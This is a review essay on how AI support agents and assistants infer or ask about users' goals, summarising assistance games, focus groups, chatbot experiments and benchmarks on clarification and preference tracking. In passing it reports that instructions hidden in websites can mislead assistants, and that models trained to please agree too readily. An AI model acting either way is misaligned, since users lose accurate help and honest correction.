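An agent should usually both infer a user's goals and ask about them. It can learn a good deal by observing what the user does, without interrupting, and can notice when something has changed. But different goals can lead to the same behaviour, and someone who wants help to change does not yet behave as they would like to. Asking can help in both cases, although questions take effort to answer and make some people feel judged. The studies of asking concern the overlap between an agent's user model and the user's self-model, but none of them measures it directly.

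### Learning from what people do

John may say that he loves swimming because he likes to think of himself as a swimmer. Getting up at six every Thursday to swim is better evidence that he loves it, because he gives up an hour's sleep to do it. Chen, who favours asking, acknowledges that direct questions about values can produce incomplete or hypothetical answers that may not reflect what people do. John's behaviour also provides steady evidence without him having to fill in anything.

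In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent observes what someone does and infers their goals as the reward function that would explain that behaviour, rather than receiving a reward function from a designer.

John's agent can learn something about his goals from his choices, without asking him. Suppose it thinks he either values fitness and variety equally or cares about little except fitness, and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. It assumes that, given a choice between a swim and a run, he would swim 70 per cent of the time in the first case and 30 per cent in the second. When John swims, the probability that he values both equally rises to 0.7. After a second swim it is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84, and after a third it is about 0.93.

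### Assistance games

In this example, John behaves as if nobody were watching. If he knew that the agent was learning from him, he could help it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes this situation as a game between a human and a robot. Researchers now call such games assistance games.

Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). It depends on the state of the world (s), what the human does (a_H), what the robot does (a_R) and a set of numbers (θ) that describes the human's goals, such as the weights John gives to fitness and variety. Only the human knows θ, but both players know its possible values and how likely each was at the start.

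Because the human and the robot share the reward, the robot does better if it learns what the human wants, and the human does better by teaching it. Nobody has to program either aim separately. For example, John might go to the pool in the first week, even though a run would be more convenient, to show that he likes variety.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found this kind of teaching when they computed solutions to larger games in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The human chose instructive actions, and the robot interpreted them as instruction and achieved more for the human as a result. Earlier methods quickly became impractical as the number of possible goals grew. Malik and colleagues greatly reduced the computation by using the fact that the human already knows everything the robot is trying to find out. Their method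 also works without assuming that the human acts rationally.

An agent built this way does not treat its first guess as John's goal, and it may do better to wait when it is unsure. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a paper on these games, mentions a robot that becomes less confident after seeing certain human actions and so chooses not to act. This design makes the best case for inference because it replaces an agent that silently builds a profile of John with one that allows for errors in its profile.

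Some of the assumptions fit John badly, though. In the 2016 game, θ never changes, but John got bored with running. If he ran 20 times before that happened, the agent in the example would need to see 20 swims to get back to even odds. It could give less weight to old behaviour, but then it would take longer to become sure of anything.

Teaching is demanding too. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the human's best action generally depends on what the robot currently believes about the goal. To choose the most instructive workout, John would have to keep track of what the agent thinks he wants and know how it learns. Most people would find it easier to tell the agent what they want.

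### Behaviour that people want to change

Chen and colleagues object that behavioural data shows an agent only what a user does now or did in the past, whereas a support agent is meant to help users do what they are not yet doing. If John meant to run three times a week but ran once, an agent that learned only from his sessions would infer that he wanted to run about once a week.

A defender of inference can reply that the agent should look at more than the sessions. John installed the agent, bought goggles and sets an alarm for six that he switches off. This behaviour suggests that he wants to exercise more than he does. Zhao and colleagues' system drew this kind of conclusion from screenshots. So the objection is strong against an agent that only counts runs, but weaker against one that sees most of what John does.

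However, an agent that sees most of what John does intrudes heavily on his privacy. One participant in Chen and colleagues' focus groups said that the agent seemed to notice everything and that people don't normally like being tracked too much.

Inference also tends to work less well for unusual users, because a system with little data about someone has to fall back on what most people do. *Misalignment in Semantic User Model Elicitation via Conversational Agents* (Berka, Balata and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about navigation for visually impaired people, for whom data from the average pedestrian would be a poor guide. Some cross a street only at traffic lights, while others will not cross where there are trams. Someone who uses a white cane needs directions for finding a crossing, while someone with a guide dog does not.

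### Goals or mistakes?

John skips his run three Tuesdays in a row. He may still want to get fit but give in to tiredness, or he may no longer care. If the agent expects him to skip 60 per cent of his runs in either case, no number of skipped runs will change the probability it assigns to each explanation.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, 2018) argues that an agent can't infer a person's goals from their actions alone. The agent also needs a theory of how the person gets from goals to actions, and the actions don't settle which theory is right. In the extreme case, a man who always does what he most wants behaves exactly like a man with the opposite wants who always does what he least wants. We reject the second description because of what we already assume about people.

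Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation, does not solve this. "John does what he wants" is about as simple as an explanation can be, but it implies that he wants to be on the sofa and needs no support agent.

One reply is that people infer each other's goals all the time. John's sister can probably tell whether he is tired or has given up, because she knows how tiredness affects people, and him in particular. Designers can give an agent assumptions of this kind, or the agent can learn them from other users. Malik and colleagues' method does not require John to be rational, but the agent still needs some account of how he chooses. In the 2026 formulation, too, the human's actions determine the robot's belief about the goal only once someone has specified the strategy behind them.

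Inference is still useful, but the agent needs something besides John's actions to interpret them, most obviously what he says. His words need interpretation too, since he might claim to be motivated just to be polite. But the assumption that he usually means what he says is much easier to defend than a complete theory of how he weighs the sofa against his health. He can also correct the agent if it misunderstands him.

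### How an alignment dialogue works

Chen and colleagues divide an alignment dialogue into phases. The following version uses a skipped run on a rainy evening:

1. Initiation: The agent notices the skipped run and asks about it. It could also check in at regular intervals, or John could start the conversation himself.
2. Support conversation: The two discuss what to do now. John says it is raining. The agent might move the run to tomorrow, cancel it, suggest something else or try to persuade him to go anyway. The dialogue can end here.
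3. User model conversation: If the agent needs to know more, it asks what lies behind his answer. John may reply that he hates getting cold and wet, which suggests that he values comfort.
4. Update: The agent adds this to its user model, or it drops the subject if John doesn't want to talk about it.

The second and third phases often overlap. When John complained about his schedule, the agent first asked whether he was still motivated, a third-phase question, and then returned to what he would like to do instead.

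A dialogue that ends after the second phase solves only today's problem. If the agent replaces Tuesday's run with a swim but records nothing, it will suggest the run again next Tuesday. Asking about the reason also helps the agent generalise. If John dislikes getting cold and wet, a bicycle ride in the rain is no better than a run. One focus group participant was annoyed when the agent suggested a second outdoor activity after the user had complained about the rain.

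Even this procedure relies on inference. When John has not said anything, the agent has to guess from a skipped session that there is something to discuss. It then asks John why he skipped the session, because it could not infer which explanation was right.

### What the agent stores

In the semantic user model of Berka and colleagues, activities form a tree with two kinds of branch. One activity can be a way of doing another, as taking the bus is a way of going to work. It can also be a part of another, as buying a ticket is a part of taking the bus. The agent links activities to the values they promote or demote, and records where the user needs assistance. Part of such a model for John might look like this:

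| Activity | Place in the tree | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running by the river | A way of exercising | Health | Variety |
| Swimming | A way of exercising | Health, variety | Saving time |
| Playing football | A way of exercising | Health, variety, company | Safety (his knee) |
| Catching the bus to the pool | A part of swimming | | |

If the pool is closed, the agent can look for another form of exercise that promotes health and variety. It finds football, but the model also contains a reason to hesitate. The agent can explain this to John in terms he recognises, which would be harder if it had only learned statistical weights from his movements.

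The agent can also use the structure to decide what to ask. In Berka and colleagues' system, one part of the program tracks what information is missing from the tree, and another turns each gap into a question. If John adds cycling and no values are attached to it yet, the program asks which values cycling promotes.

Chen and colleagues built a prototype that uses such answers to advise people with type 2 diabetes. The program converts a sentence such as "I love walking" into three linked items: the user's name, "like" and "walking". It adds them to a network of facts about that person, which also holds blood sugar readings, values and the doctor's recommendations. A second network contains medical knowledge about diabetes and its treatment.

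The prototype first uses the medical knowledge to decide what kind of change the person needs, then the personal network to choose a form that suits them. If someone needs more physical activity, it might suggest the gym or a walk with the family, depending on what that person likes. According to Chen, such a system could also ask for more information or hold back a recommendation until it knows enough. She presents the prototype as a demonstration of feasibility and leaves evaluation with a range of user profiles to future work, so it doesn't show that patients would get better advice.

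### Asking travellers about their routes

Berka and colleagues tested whether a conversational agent could build a semantic user model by asking people questions. They ran two studies with visually impaired Czech speakers, seven in the first and eight in the second. The agent asked about journeys, the steps they involve and the values behind people's choices.

In the first study, participants spoke Czech and a researcher typed what they said into the system, because speech recognition for Czech was unreliable. The conversation could last up to 45 minutes. The system averaged 38.2 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, a score that counts as unacceptable.

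Many participants didn't understand what the agent meant by a "value" or by a more concrete version of an activity. Some reversed the relationship between activities and values. One apparently meant that having a friend there made swimming better, but the agent recorded the friend's presence as a value that swimming promoted. Others named something negative, such as fear, as a value.

For the second study, the researchers made the questions simpler and more specific. The agent asked about "routes" to a restaurant and to the doctor, and fixed the depth of the tree. Participants had a tutorial first and chose values from a list of seven: comfort, health, independence, safety, socializing, time-management and wealth. This time they spoke English to an automatic speech recogniser. The usability score rose to 59.7, a statistically significant improvement but still marginally acceptable. Because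 the researchers changed so much at once, and tested different people, the scores don't show which change helped.

Berka and colleagues describe a chain of misunderstandings. People who do not understand how the model is organised tend to misunderstand its concepts, then don't know how to answer, and the system misinterprets their answers. For example, the speech recogniser transcribed "on foot" as "on food" and "by foot" as "buy food", and it transcribed "health" as "house" three times in a row.

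The agent tried to catch such errors through grounding, which meant repeating what it had understood and asking whether that was correct. This worked when it took "well maybe" for the name of an activity, because the participant said no. But some participants confirmed wrong information because they didn't notice the mistake or couldn't be bothered to correct it, and the wrong information stayed in their user models. A user's "yes" is therefore weaker evidence that the models match than it seems. In the first study, the checking also made the conversation slow and annoying.

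Speech recognition causes problems of its own, and participants in the second study were not speaking their first language. But confusion about values would remain even if the agent recognized every word correctly. The fixed list helped people understand what kind of answer to give, but it leaves out anything its designers did not think of, such as the view of the river that keeps John on the same route.

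### Feeling judged

Chen and colleagues used focus groups to find out how people would like an agent to talk to them when its support doesn't suit them. *Acquiring Semantic Knowledge for User Model Updates via Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) also reports on such focus groups. Both papers describe six scenarios and 13 participants, in groups of seven and six, with an average age of 26, so they evidently draw on the same sessions and count as one study.

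The participants read written conversations between an agent and a fictional user. In some versions the agent asked only practical questions, and in others it also asked about the user's values. Most participants did not prefer the versions with questions about values, which they found annoying or irrelevant even when they understood why the agent was asking. One participant said that a question about whether health was more important than comfort just made them feel guilty.

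Participants thought the agent sounded sarcastic or passive-aggressive when it acknowledged that something was important to the user, even when the message was meant to be supportive. They preferred the agent to suggest an alternative, and generally wanted it to start the conversation while leaving them room to influence it. However, one participant liked the deeper questions and chose the version that asked about reasons because they felt the agent was trying to understand them.

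Chen and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the bad reactions. Values may be too abstract, the conversation may become personal too quickly, the timing may be wrong, or a request for reasons may sound like a demand for justification. The remedy would depend on the cause. An agent could fix bad timing by waiting until the weekend, but it would need to reword a question that sounds like a demand for justification.

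The participants were few and young, and they were reading about someone else. People may react differently when an agent asks about their own reasons and then uses the answer to give them something they want. They may also feel worse when they have skipped the run themselves.

### Open questions or a list?

A larger experiment had people talk about their own goals. Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2025), in *Why don't you do what you said you would?*, recruited 234 participants online. Each told a chatbot about a health goal and three situations that might make it hard to stick to. The chatbot then discussed one of these situations with them, using one of three randomly assigned strategies:

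- Exploratory: four open questions, beginning with what influenced the participant's choice and going on to why it was important, what feeling it gave them and why.
- Focused: open questions about the social side of the situation, then the context, then personal values.
- Structured choice: the same three questions, with lists of answers to choose from.

At the end, the chatbot summarised the reasons the participant had given. Participants rated how accurate and complete the summary was, each on a scale from 1 to 5, and rated the conversation on a scale from 1 to 7:

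| Average rating | Exploratory | Focused | Structured choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.03 | 4.06 | 3.96 |
| Completeness | 4.12 | 4.17 | 3.78 |
| Experience of the conversation | 4.13 | 4.37 | 4.41 |

Participants found summaries based on lists less complete than those based on focused questions. They also had a worse experience with the exploratory conversations than with the focused ones. Both differences were statistically significant, but the strategies did not differ clearly in accuracy. The paper's text and tables give different values for some regression coefficients, but the same direction for these results.

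Chen and colleagues think people found the exploratory questions less pleasant because they took more time and effort. That is plausible, but the focused questions were also open-ended, and people liked them about as much as the lists. People may therefore have disliked the repeated "why" more than having to answer in their own words. The fourth question, "Why is that?", brought out new information only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for the first.

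Ratings also differed by education. Participants with a degree rated the exploratory conversations lowest (4.02) and the focused ones highest (4.42), while those with only a high school education rated the exploratory conversations 4.43 and the focused ones 4.25. Each of these two high school groups had only 17 to 24 people, but the result suggests that one way of asking may not suit everybody.

Asking directly about values was not very productive. Among participants who got the focused questions, 51 per cent said something new in reply to the one about values, and 30 per cent of those replies mentioned a value, which is about 15 per cent of participants. The exploratory question "Why is it important to you?" did almost as well, at about 14 per cent, without using the word "value". People who had just described their social situation or what they felt obliged to do often mentioned values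 unprompted. An agent might therefore learn more by asking John who he runs with than by asking him what matters to him.

After the focus groups, Chen and colleagues expected the exploratory questions to cause more shame and guilt, but they found no significant difference between the strategies. Participants' general tendency to feel shame was a much better predictor. Every participant had to answer questions about failing to stick to a goal, so the experiment cannot show whether being asked at all makes people feel worse. Those who got the exploratory questions did report less pride in their achievements, perhaps because repeated questions about why something matters can sound like doubts that it matters.

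The completeness ratings do not measure overlap between the user model and the self-model. The chatbot filled a template with what participants had just said, so a summary could seem accurate because it repeated their own words. The chatbot also gave no support afterward, so the experiment does not show which strategy leads to better help.

### When is a question worth asking?

Chen and colleagues suspect that users face a trade-off between privacy, correct support and effort. An agent that neither tracks users nor asks them anything is unlikely to support them correctly. Their participants differed in which of the three they would rather compromise on. One wanted the agent to ask every time whether they felt like exercising, even when they were tired. Another wanted it to move the exercise to less tiring days without asking.

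Suppose the agent again thinks there is a 50% chance that John values fitness and variety equally and a 50% chance that he cares about little except fitness. In the first case, a swim is the best choice. In the second, a swim is worth 0.70 to him and a run 0.83, so he loses 0.13 if the agent suggests a swim. Without asking, the agent does best to suggest a swim, which will be wrong half the time. A truthful answer would therefore gain John 0.5 × 0.13, or 0.065, on average, so asking is worthwhile if answering bothers him less than that.

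After watching the user choose three swims, the agent is 93 per cent sure that he values variety. Asking the same question now would gain him only about 0.01 for the next session, so observation can make a question unnecessary. But if the answer will guide fifty sessions, the gain is fifty times as large, and even a small doubt may justify asking it.

This favours asking early about lasting facts, such as why John exercises, and rarely about temporary ones, such as whether he feels like running tonight. It also favours asking whenever a mistake would have serious consequences. Even if the agent is 95 per cent sure that John's knee has healed, it should ask before sending him to play football. A question is not worth asking if the answer would not change what the agent does or says.

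The burden a question places on the user also depends on how the agent asks it. One participant in the focus groups saw no point in a question about convenience and was confused by it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agent explain why it is asking. "If you tell me what you dislike about running, I can suggest something else" gives John a reason to answer and sounds less like an accusation than "Why didn't you go?"

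### Using both

Asking and observing can each make the other more useful. Suppose John tells the agent that he still wants to get fit but finds it hard to go out in the rain. The agent now expects him to skip 80 per cent of his runs on wet evenings and 20 per cent on dry ones if he is still keen, and 60 per cent in any weather if he has lost interest. Before John's answer, the agent could not tell from a skipped run whether he had lost interest, and his behaviour could not supply the kind of assumption it needed. Now, if he skips a run on a dry evening, the probability that he has lost interest rises from 0.5 to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. If he skips a few more dry evenings, the agent has good reason to ask again.

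An agent can also check what a user says against his behaviour. If John says he loves swimming but cancels six swims in a row, the agent should stop relying on his old answer and find out why he cancelled. It shouldn't simply overrule him, because he may still love swimming but find the pool too crowded now.

Assistance games could in principle include all this. The 2016 definition doesn't limit the players' actions to physical ones, so they can include the robot's questions and the human's answers. The robot would then ask whenever the answer was worth more than the trouble of giving it, and nobody would have to write a schedule of questions. Designers would still need to quantify that trouble. The focus groups suggest that it varies with the wording, the timing and the person, so the agent would also have to learn how much trouble different questions are for John.

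A practical compromise is for the agent to infer a likely answer and let John confirm or change it. Similarly, Chen and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions could offer a list and then let users answer in their own words. This takes less effort than an open question and avoids the limits of a fixed list. Berka and colleagues' participants sometimes confirmed mistakes, so the agent should check important points by asking about a consequence. "Shall I suggest cycling when the pool is closed?" is harder to approve without thinking than "You value variety. Is that correct?" It also lets John point out a problem, such as not owning a bicycle.

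## How well do current AI assistants track what their users want?

Current AI assistants can usually act on a clear request, but in tests they often miss what a user leaves unsaid, and they may keep using an outdated stored goal. Most of the evidence is about general-purpose assistants built on language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, rather than support agents like John's. Much of it comes from models that developers have since replaced. One study compares a model's guesses about people with what those people reported themselves, but the guesses are about how a shared task is going, not what people want from their lives.

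### Where an assistant keeps its user model

A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, basing each piece on all the text it has been given so far, called its context. John's agent could be a language model instructed to help people exercise. Nobody would have to design a tree of activities and values for it, but its user model would be spread over several places.

One place an assistant gets information about a user is the conversation. If John writes that he is bored with running, that sentence is in the context and can affect everything the assistant writes afterwards. When he starts a new conversation, the sentence is gone unless a program copies it over. *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking* (Jain and Khurana, 2026) describes most language-model agents as keeping nothing beyond a short context. Such an agent may learn something important in one conversation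 and contradict it in the next.

Developers let assistants save notes about a user or read a project's files, and add the relevant material to the context of later conversations. A note such as "Runs on Tuesdays at six" is easy to read and to correct, but it doesn't show whether the user still likes the plan or ever agreed to it. *Dialogue is the Plan* (İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) objects that agents treat memory as private storage, and argues that they should keep what someone mentioned, or what the agent inferred, separate from what both sides have accepted.

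The rest of the user model is in the network's internal state. As the network processes John's message, it computes arrays of numbers that determine what it writes next. These can reflect unwritten guesses about him, such as that he is a beginner or in a hurry. The guesses depend on training, and therefore on what people who write like John usually want. Researchers can decode some of them, but not as easily as they can read a note.

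This makes it harder to measure how closely the assistant's model of John matches his goals. A researcher can ask both of them the same questions, but the assistant generates its answers when asked, and they may not match whatever shapes its suggestions. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) uses "understands" only for the representations an agent maintains and the actions it produces. By that definition, an assistant has not fully understood John if it correctly answers "Does John want variety?" and then plans four weeks of running.

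### What developers tell assistants to infer

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which the company published in January 2026, sets out how Claude should behave and plays a part in its training. Among the things it asks Claude to consider are three layers of what a user wants:

- Immediate desires: what the person is asking for, taken neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from.
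- Final goals: the motive behind the request. Someone who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them.
- Background desiderata: standards the person might not mention even if asked about their goals, such as staying in the same programming language.

The first two correspond roughly to John's instruction and his goal. Background desiderata are harder to discover, because John wouldn't think to mention that he wants to exercise near a bus stop until the agent suggests a lake with no road to it.

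Anthropic also wants Claude to respect users' right to make their own decisions and to consider their long-term wellbeing. It warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It gives no formula for identifying such requests, so Claude has to judge whether the user's answer would be worth the interruption.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a similar document called the Model Spec. The October 2025 version distinguishes "misaligned goals" from "execution errors" (OpenAI, 2025). An assistant has misaligned goals when it pursues the wrong objective, for example because it takes "clean up my desktop" to mean deleting all the files, or because instructions hidden in a website mislead it. To prevent this, OpenAI says the assistant should consider which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's intent,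 and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a further update on 18 August 2026, which clarified how assistants should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits.

Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might not always behave as intended. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call OpenAI's document a "north star" and present tests of how well models follow it. The documents are good evidence that developers want assistants to look beyond the literal request, but they don't show that the assistants succeed.

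### Did it misunderstand, or just do it badly?

Suppose John asks an AI assistant for a month of varied exercise and gets a plan that contains only running. The assistant may have misunderstood him, or it may have understood him and planned badly. A clarifying question would help only in the first case.

A test that scores only the finished plan can't distinguish these cases. İnan and colleagues make the same point about an agent that books the wrong flight. A capability evaluation would look at how the agent used its booking tools, but the mistake may have come earlier, when the agent settled on an interpretation without checking it. They want evaluators to examine whether an agent pointed out ambiguity before acting.

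One way to find out why an assistant missed a user's goal is to state the goal and see whether the assistant does better. If John repeats that he wants variety and the next exercise plan is still all running, the problem is in the planning. Another way is to check what information the assistant had. It could not have known that John wanted variety if he never mentioned it and it didn't ask, but if he mentioned it three times, the assistant had the information and failed to use it.

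### Fewer questions than a person would ask

People establish much of their common ground through small acts, such as asking "Which one?", saying "Right" or correcting themselves. In 2024, Shaikh and colleagues had language models write turns in existing dialogues and compared those turns with what people had said. According to Lindley and colleagues' summary, the models produced fewer of these grounding acts and appeared to proceed as if common ground already existed.

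That finding is out of date for the particular models tested, but later work found a similar gap. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) analysed logs of people talking to assistants and found that the assistants were three times less likely than the people to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to follow up with a further request. Some products have changed since. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) mentions that Microsoft's Copilot Researcher responds to a first query with clarifying questions. It also mentions two studies from 2026 that found people and AI settling on the same words for things.

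A model can repeat a phrase without following the plan, so a question or a shared word does not prove that two parties understand each other. Poelitz and colleagues therefore designed a task that a pair can complete only by coordinating their actions. A helper sees a target pattern made of four tiles. A worker has 24 tiles, many of them alike, and has to rebuild the pattern from the helper's typed instructions. Forty people each played one role while GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, played the other. Each pair did a practice puzzle and then four more, which used the same tiles in new arrangements. In half the pairs, the helper received snapshots of the worker's board.

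When the person is the helper, the set-up is a little like John's, in that the person knows what the result should look like and the assistant has to find out. But the researchers supply the pattern, as they supplied the goals in the earlier team experiments, so the task does not test whether the assistant can discover what a person cares about.

Pairs reproduced the pattern significantly more often when the helper could see snapshots of the board. They did not get more accurate from one puzzle to the next, although the researchers had expected them to, based on earlier studies of human pairs. There were fewer questions and corrections without the snapshots, even though one would expect more to make up for what the helper couldn't see.

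The logs give some idea why. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 was the helper and couldn't see the board. The person placed a tile and asked whether it was right. The model replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and moved on to the next instruction instead of asking the person to describe the board. In another conversation, a person told the model to rotate a tile by 90 degrees, and had to repeat the correction when the tile came up in the next puzzle.

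These look like different failures. The model that moved on did not try to get the information it was missing. The one that needed the same correction twice had been told about the rotation but did not use that information later.

People also adapted to the model more than it adapted to them. When GPT-4.1 was the worker, it referred to tiles by ID numbers that only it had at first, and many people began using the numbers too. The two vocabularies then matched more closely, but only because people learned the model's terms, sometimes memorising which number belonged to which tile.

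The study had only ten people in each combination of role and view. It included no human pairs doing the same task, so its expectations come from older experiments, some of which used speech instead of typing. GPT-4.1 was the only model the researchers tested as a partner, and they expect other models to behave differently. They used the newer GPT-5.2 to classify the messages but did not test how well it could build the pattern.

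Users also make it harder for assistants to track their goals. Lindley and colleagues cite 2026 research in which people gave AI models infrequent and poor feedback, and Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which people made less effort to repair a misunderstanding when they believed they were talking to a machine. An assistant that relies on users to object may therefore misunderstand them for a long time.

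### Guessing what a collaborator is thinking

*Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and comes closer to comparing a user model with a self-model. The researchers recorded 25 pairs of people doing the Map Task, an established exercise in which a "guide" describes a route and a "follower" draws it. The pairs communicated by text, and in about half of them the guide could watch the drawing.

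Participants reported what they were thinking at three points during the task. Afterwards, they chose labels for every message and pen stroke to describe how they had seen the team's goal, their partner's intent and their own reasoning at the time, which produced 2,987 labelled actions. The researchers then gave language models the history of a session, including earlier labels and a profile of the participant, and had them predict the next labels.

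The table gives the range of scores for four models that had no special training on the data: GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. The last column shows how often, on average, participants in the test sessions chose the most common label.

| What the models predicted | Followers | Guides | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| View of the team's goal | 64–75% | 35–56% | 57% |
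| View of the partner's intent | 67–76% | 34–58% | 65% |
| Own reasoning | 52–60% | 23–32% | 42% |

Chen, Lu and colleagues conclude that models are better at inferring the shared parts of collaboration than a person's private reasoning. The scores fit that conclusion, but the last column suggests that always choosing the most common label would have worked about as well. Averaged equally over roles and conditions, Claude scored 59, 61 and 42 per cent, while a program using that rule would have scored about 57, 65 and 42. The comparison is rough, because the paper does not report the labels separately for guides and followers, and followers may have chosen the common ones more often. Still, it gives little reason to think that the models were inferring what people were thinking.

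A much smaller Qwen model, with four billion parameters, did better on followers after training on the other sessions, correctly predicting their view of the goal 81 to 88 per cent of the time and their own reasoning 65 to 70 per cent of the time. It did no better than the large models on guides. Training may have taught it how people reason in this task, or which labels they tend to pick. The reported averages imply only six test sessions, so a few unusual participants could have changed the scores noticeably.

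The labels also contain less information about goals than their names suggest. The options for "team goal" include being clear on what to do and still working it out, while those for "partner intent" include whether the partner has understood. A model that did well on this test might detect that John thinks he and the agent have misunderstood each other and still not identify that he wants to swim.

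The researchers also tested whether knowing people's mental states helps a model predict what they will do. Giving GPT-5.5 the participant's own labels raised its accuracy in predicting the follower's next type of action only from 56 to 58 per cent when the guide could see the drawing, and from 59 to 61 per cent otherwise. In the first condition, the model's predictions of followers' messages got worse. So either the labels contain little information about the next action, or the model uses them poorly.

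### Preferences that users don't state, or change

Unlike the puzzle and the Map Task, two sets of tests from 2025 involve a user's own preferences, though the users are simulated. In *UserBench* (2025), Qian, Liu and colleagues had assistants plan trips for users who started with a vague request and revealed their preferences gradually and often indirectly. On average, the models' answers matched everything the user wanted only 20 per cent of the time. Even the most advanced models uncovered fewer than 30 per cent of the preferences by actively asking. The models mostly failed because they didn't know the user's goal. For example, a model could make no mistakes in booking an early flight but never learn that the traveller hates them.

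In *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), Jiang, Hao and colleagues tested whether models keep up with changes in a user's circumstances and tastes. Their benchmark, PersonaMem, contains long conversation histories in which a simulated user changes, and the model has to pick the reply that suits the user as they are now. Models including GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o1 and Gemini 2.0 were right about half the time.

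When a user's preference has changed and the history already shows the change, asking more questions would not necessarily help. The assistant has to recognize that a later remark replaces an earlier one and use the later one. If John said in March that he loved running and in June that he was sick of it, an assistant that searches the history for "running" might find the March remark instead of the June one.

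The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Unlike a simulated user, a real traveller may not discover that she hates early flights until she sees one on the itinerary.

### Training for the whole conversation

Assistants sometimes answer at once when a question would serve the user better. One explanation is that developers often train models on ratings of single replies. If a user asks for an exercise plan, a full plan looks more helpful than a question about what they enjoy. The rating doesn't take account of the next four messages, in which the user explains what is wrong with the plan.

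*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) changes the training reward so that the model learns to prefer replies that lead to better conversations. Given a conversation and a possible reply, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation several times from that point. The researchers score each continuation on how well it achieves the user's goal, how much text it takes and how interactive it is. The average score is the original reply's reward, which they call a multiturn-aware reward.

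Suppose the assistant could either send John a plan immediately or first ask what he enjoys. After the plan, three simulated conversations score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, an average of 0.6, because only one of the simulated Johns likes it. After the question, three score 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, an average of about 0.77, so training makes the question more likely. If almost everybody liked the first plan, the same method would train the assistant not to ask.

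The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. On tests involving documents, code and mathematics, it performed 18.5 per cent better than the baselines on average, and language models used as judges rated its interactivity 46.3 per cent higher. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6 per cent and time spent fell by 10.4 per cent. These results are encouraging because they suggest that training is part of the reason models ask so few questions. Poelitz and colleagues cite them as evidence that collaboration improves when models do more to build common ground.

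The simulated user has a fixed goal and knows it from the start, so the training teaches an assistant to draw out a goal but not to notice months later that the goal has changed. A more accurate idea of the user could lead to higher satisfaction and shorter conversations, but those results don't show that the assistant's idea of the user became more accurate.

Jain and Khurana would reward agreement between the models directly. They sketch an objective for training that looks like this:

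J ≈ E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] − λ_W E[d_W] − λ_G E[d_G]

The first term is the expected reward for the task, with later rewards counting for less when γ is below 1. d_W is the distance between the agent's and the person's beliefs about how things work, and d_G is the distance between their goals. The two λs set how much each distance matters. For example, d_W goes up if John's agent estimates that a swim takes two hours and John thinks it takes one, and d_G goes up if the agent ranks fitness far above variety and John doesn't.

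Unlike the original assistance games, this formulation lets the person's goals change as they learn more. Jain and Khurana point out that current agents may treat a passing objective as a stable value. For example, an agent told that John wants to lose weight before a wedding might keep counting his calories long after the wedding.

The proposal is a research agenda, so no experiment shows that it works. Nobody can observe John's goals directly, so d_G would have to come from something like how often he rejects the agent's suggestions. Under the proposal, the agent should also contest a person's beliefs when its evidence contradicts them, rather than simply adopt them, because models trained to please already tend to agree too readily. This is hard to reconcile with a formula that penalises every difference, and the proposal lists how to measure alignment without just rewarding agreement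 as an open question.

### The plan stays, but its meaning changes

An assistant's good notes let people and software read the same goals and plans, but Lindley and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, argue that this is not enough to avoid most of these problems. A plan can stay unchanged in a file while the work around it changes. Everyone can still read the plan, but they may disagree about whether it still applies, or not realise that this is in question.

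They base this argument on three cases:

- A small scientific team working with biological data kept its notes, definitions and earlier work in a shared store for people and agents. The researchers followed four members from March to June 2026.
- Seven members of a machine-learning research team, studied from February to June 2026, coordinated through quarterly objectives, two-week work cycles and regular meetings.
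- The researchers themselves used a shared repository, the Assembly, between March and October 2026. It held goals, specifications, agent instructions and transcripts of meetings.

The scientific team had a useful practice it called question loops, in which an agent asked members one question at a time about their plans and they discussed it before answering. In one case, three people gave three different answers to the same question and had not known that they disagreed. The discussion brought the members' views closer together, but much of it never reached the agent. The record might include a decision without the reason for it, which caused trouble when someone with different expertise had to take over.

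People in the machine-learning team believed they were pursuing the same objective, but they had slightly different ideas of its priorities or of what would count as success. They often discovered these differences only at the next meeting. Agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could keep up with.

The Assembly is the clearest example of a stored goal becoming outdated. Agents consulted the goal files first because the team had designed the system that way. But people's intentions developed in meetings and while they worked on drafts, and often nobody updated the files. The repository included 186 meeting transcripts, but with so many, it was hard to tell which ones mattered to the task.

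Lindley and colleagues report that Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) found that giving agents context files made them more expensive to run and did not generally improve their success. Even a file that contains the right goal can be of little use if the agent cannot tell which parts are current.

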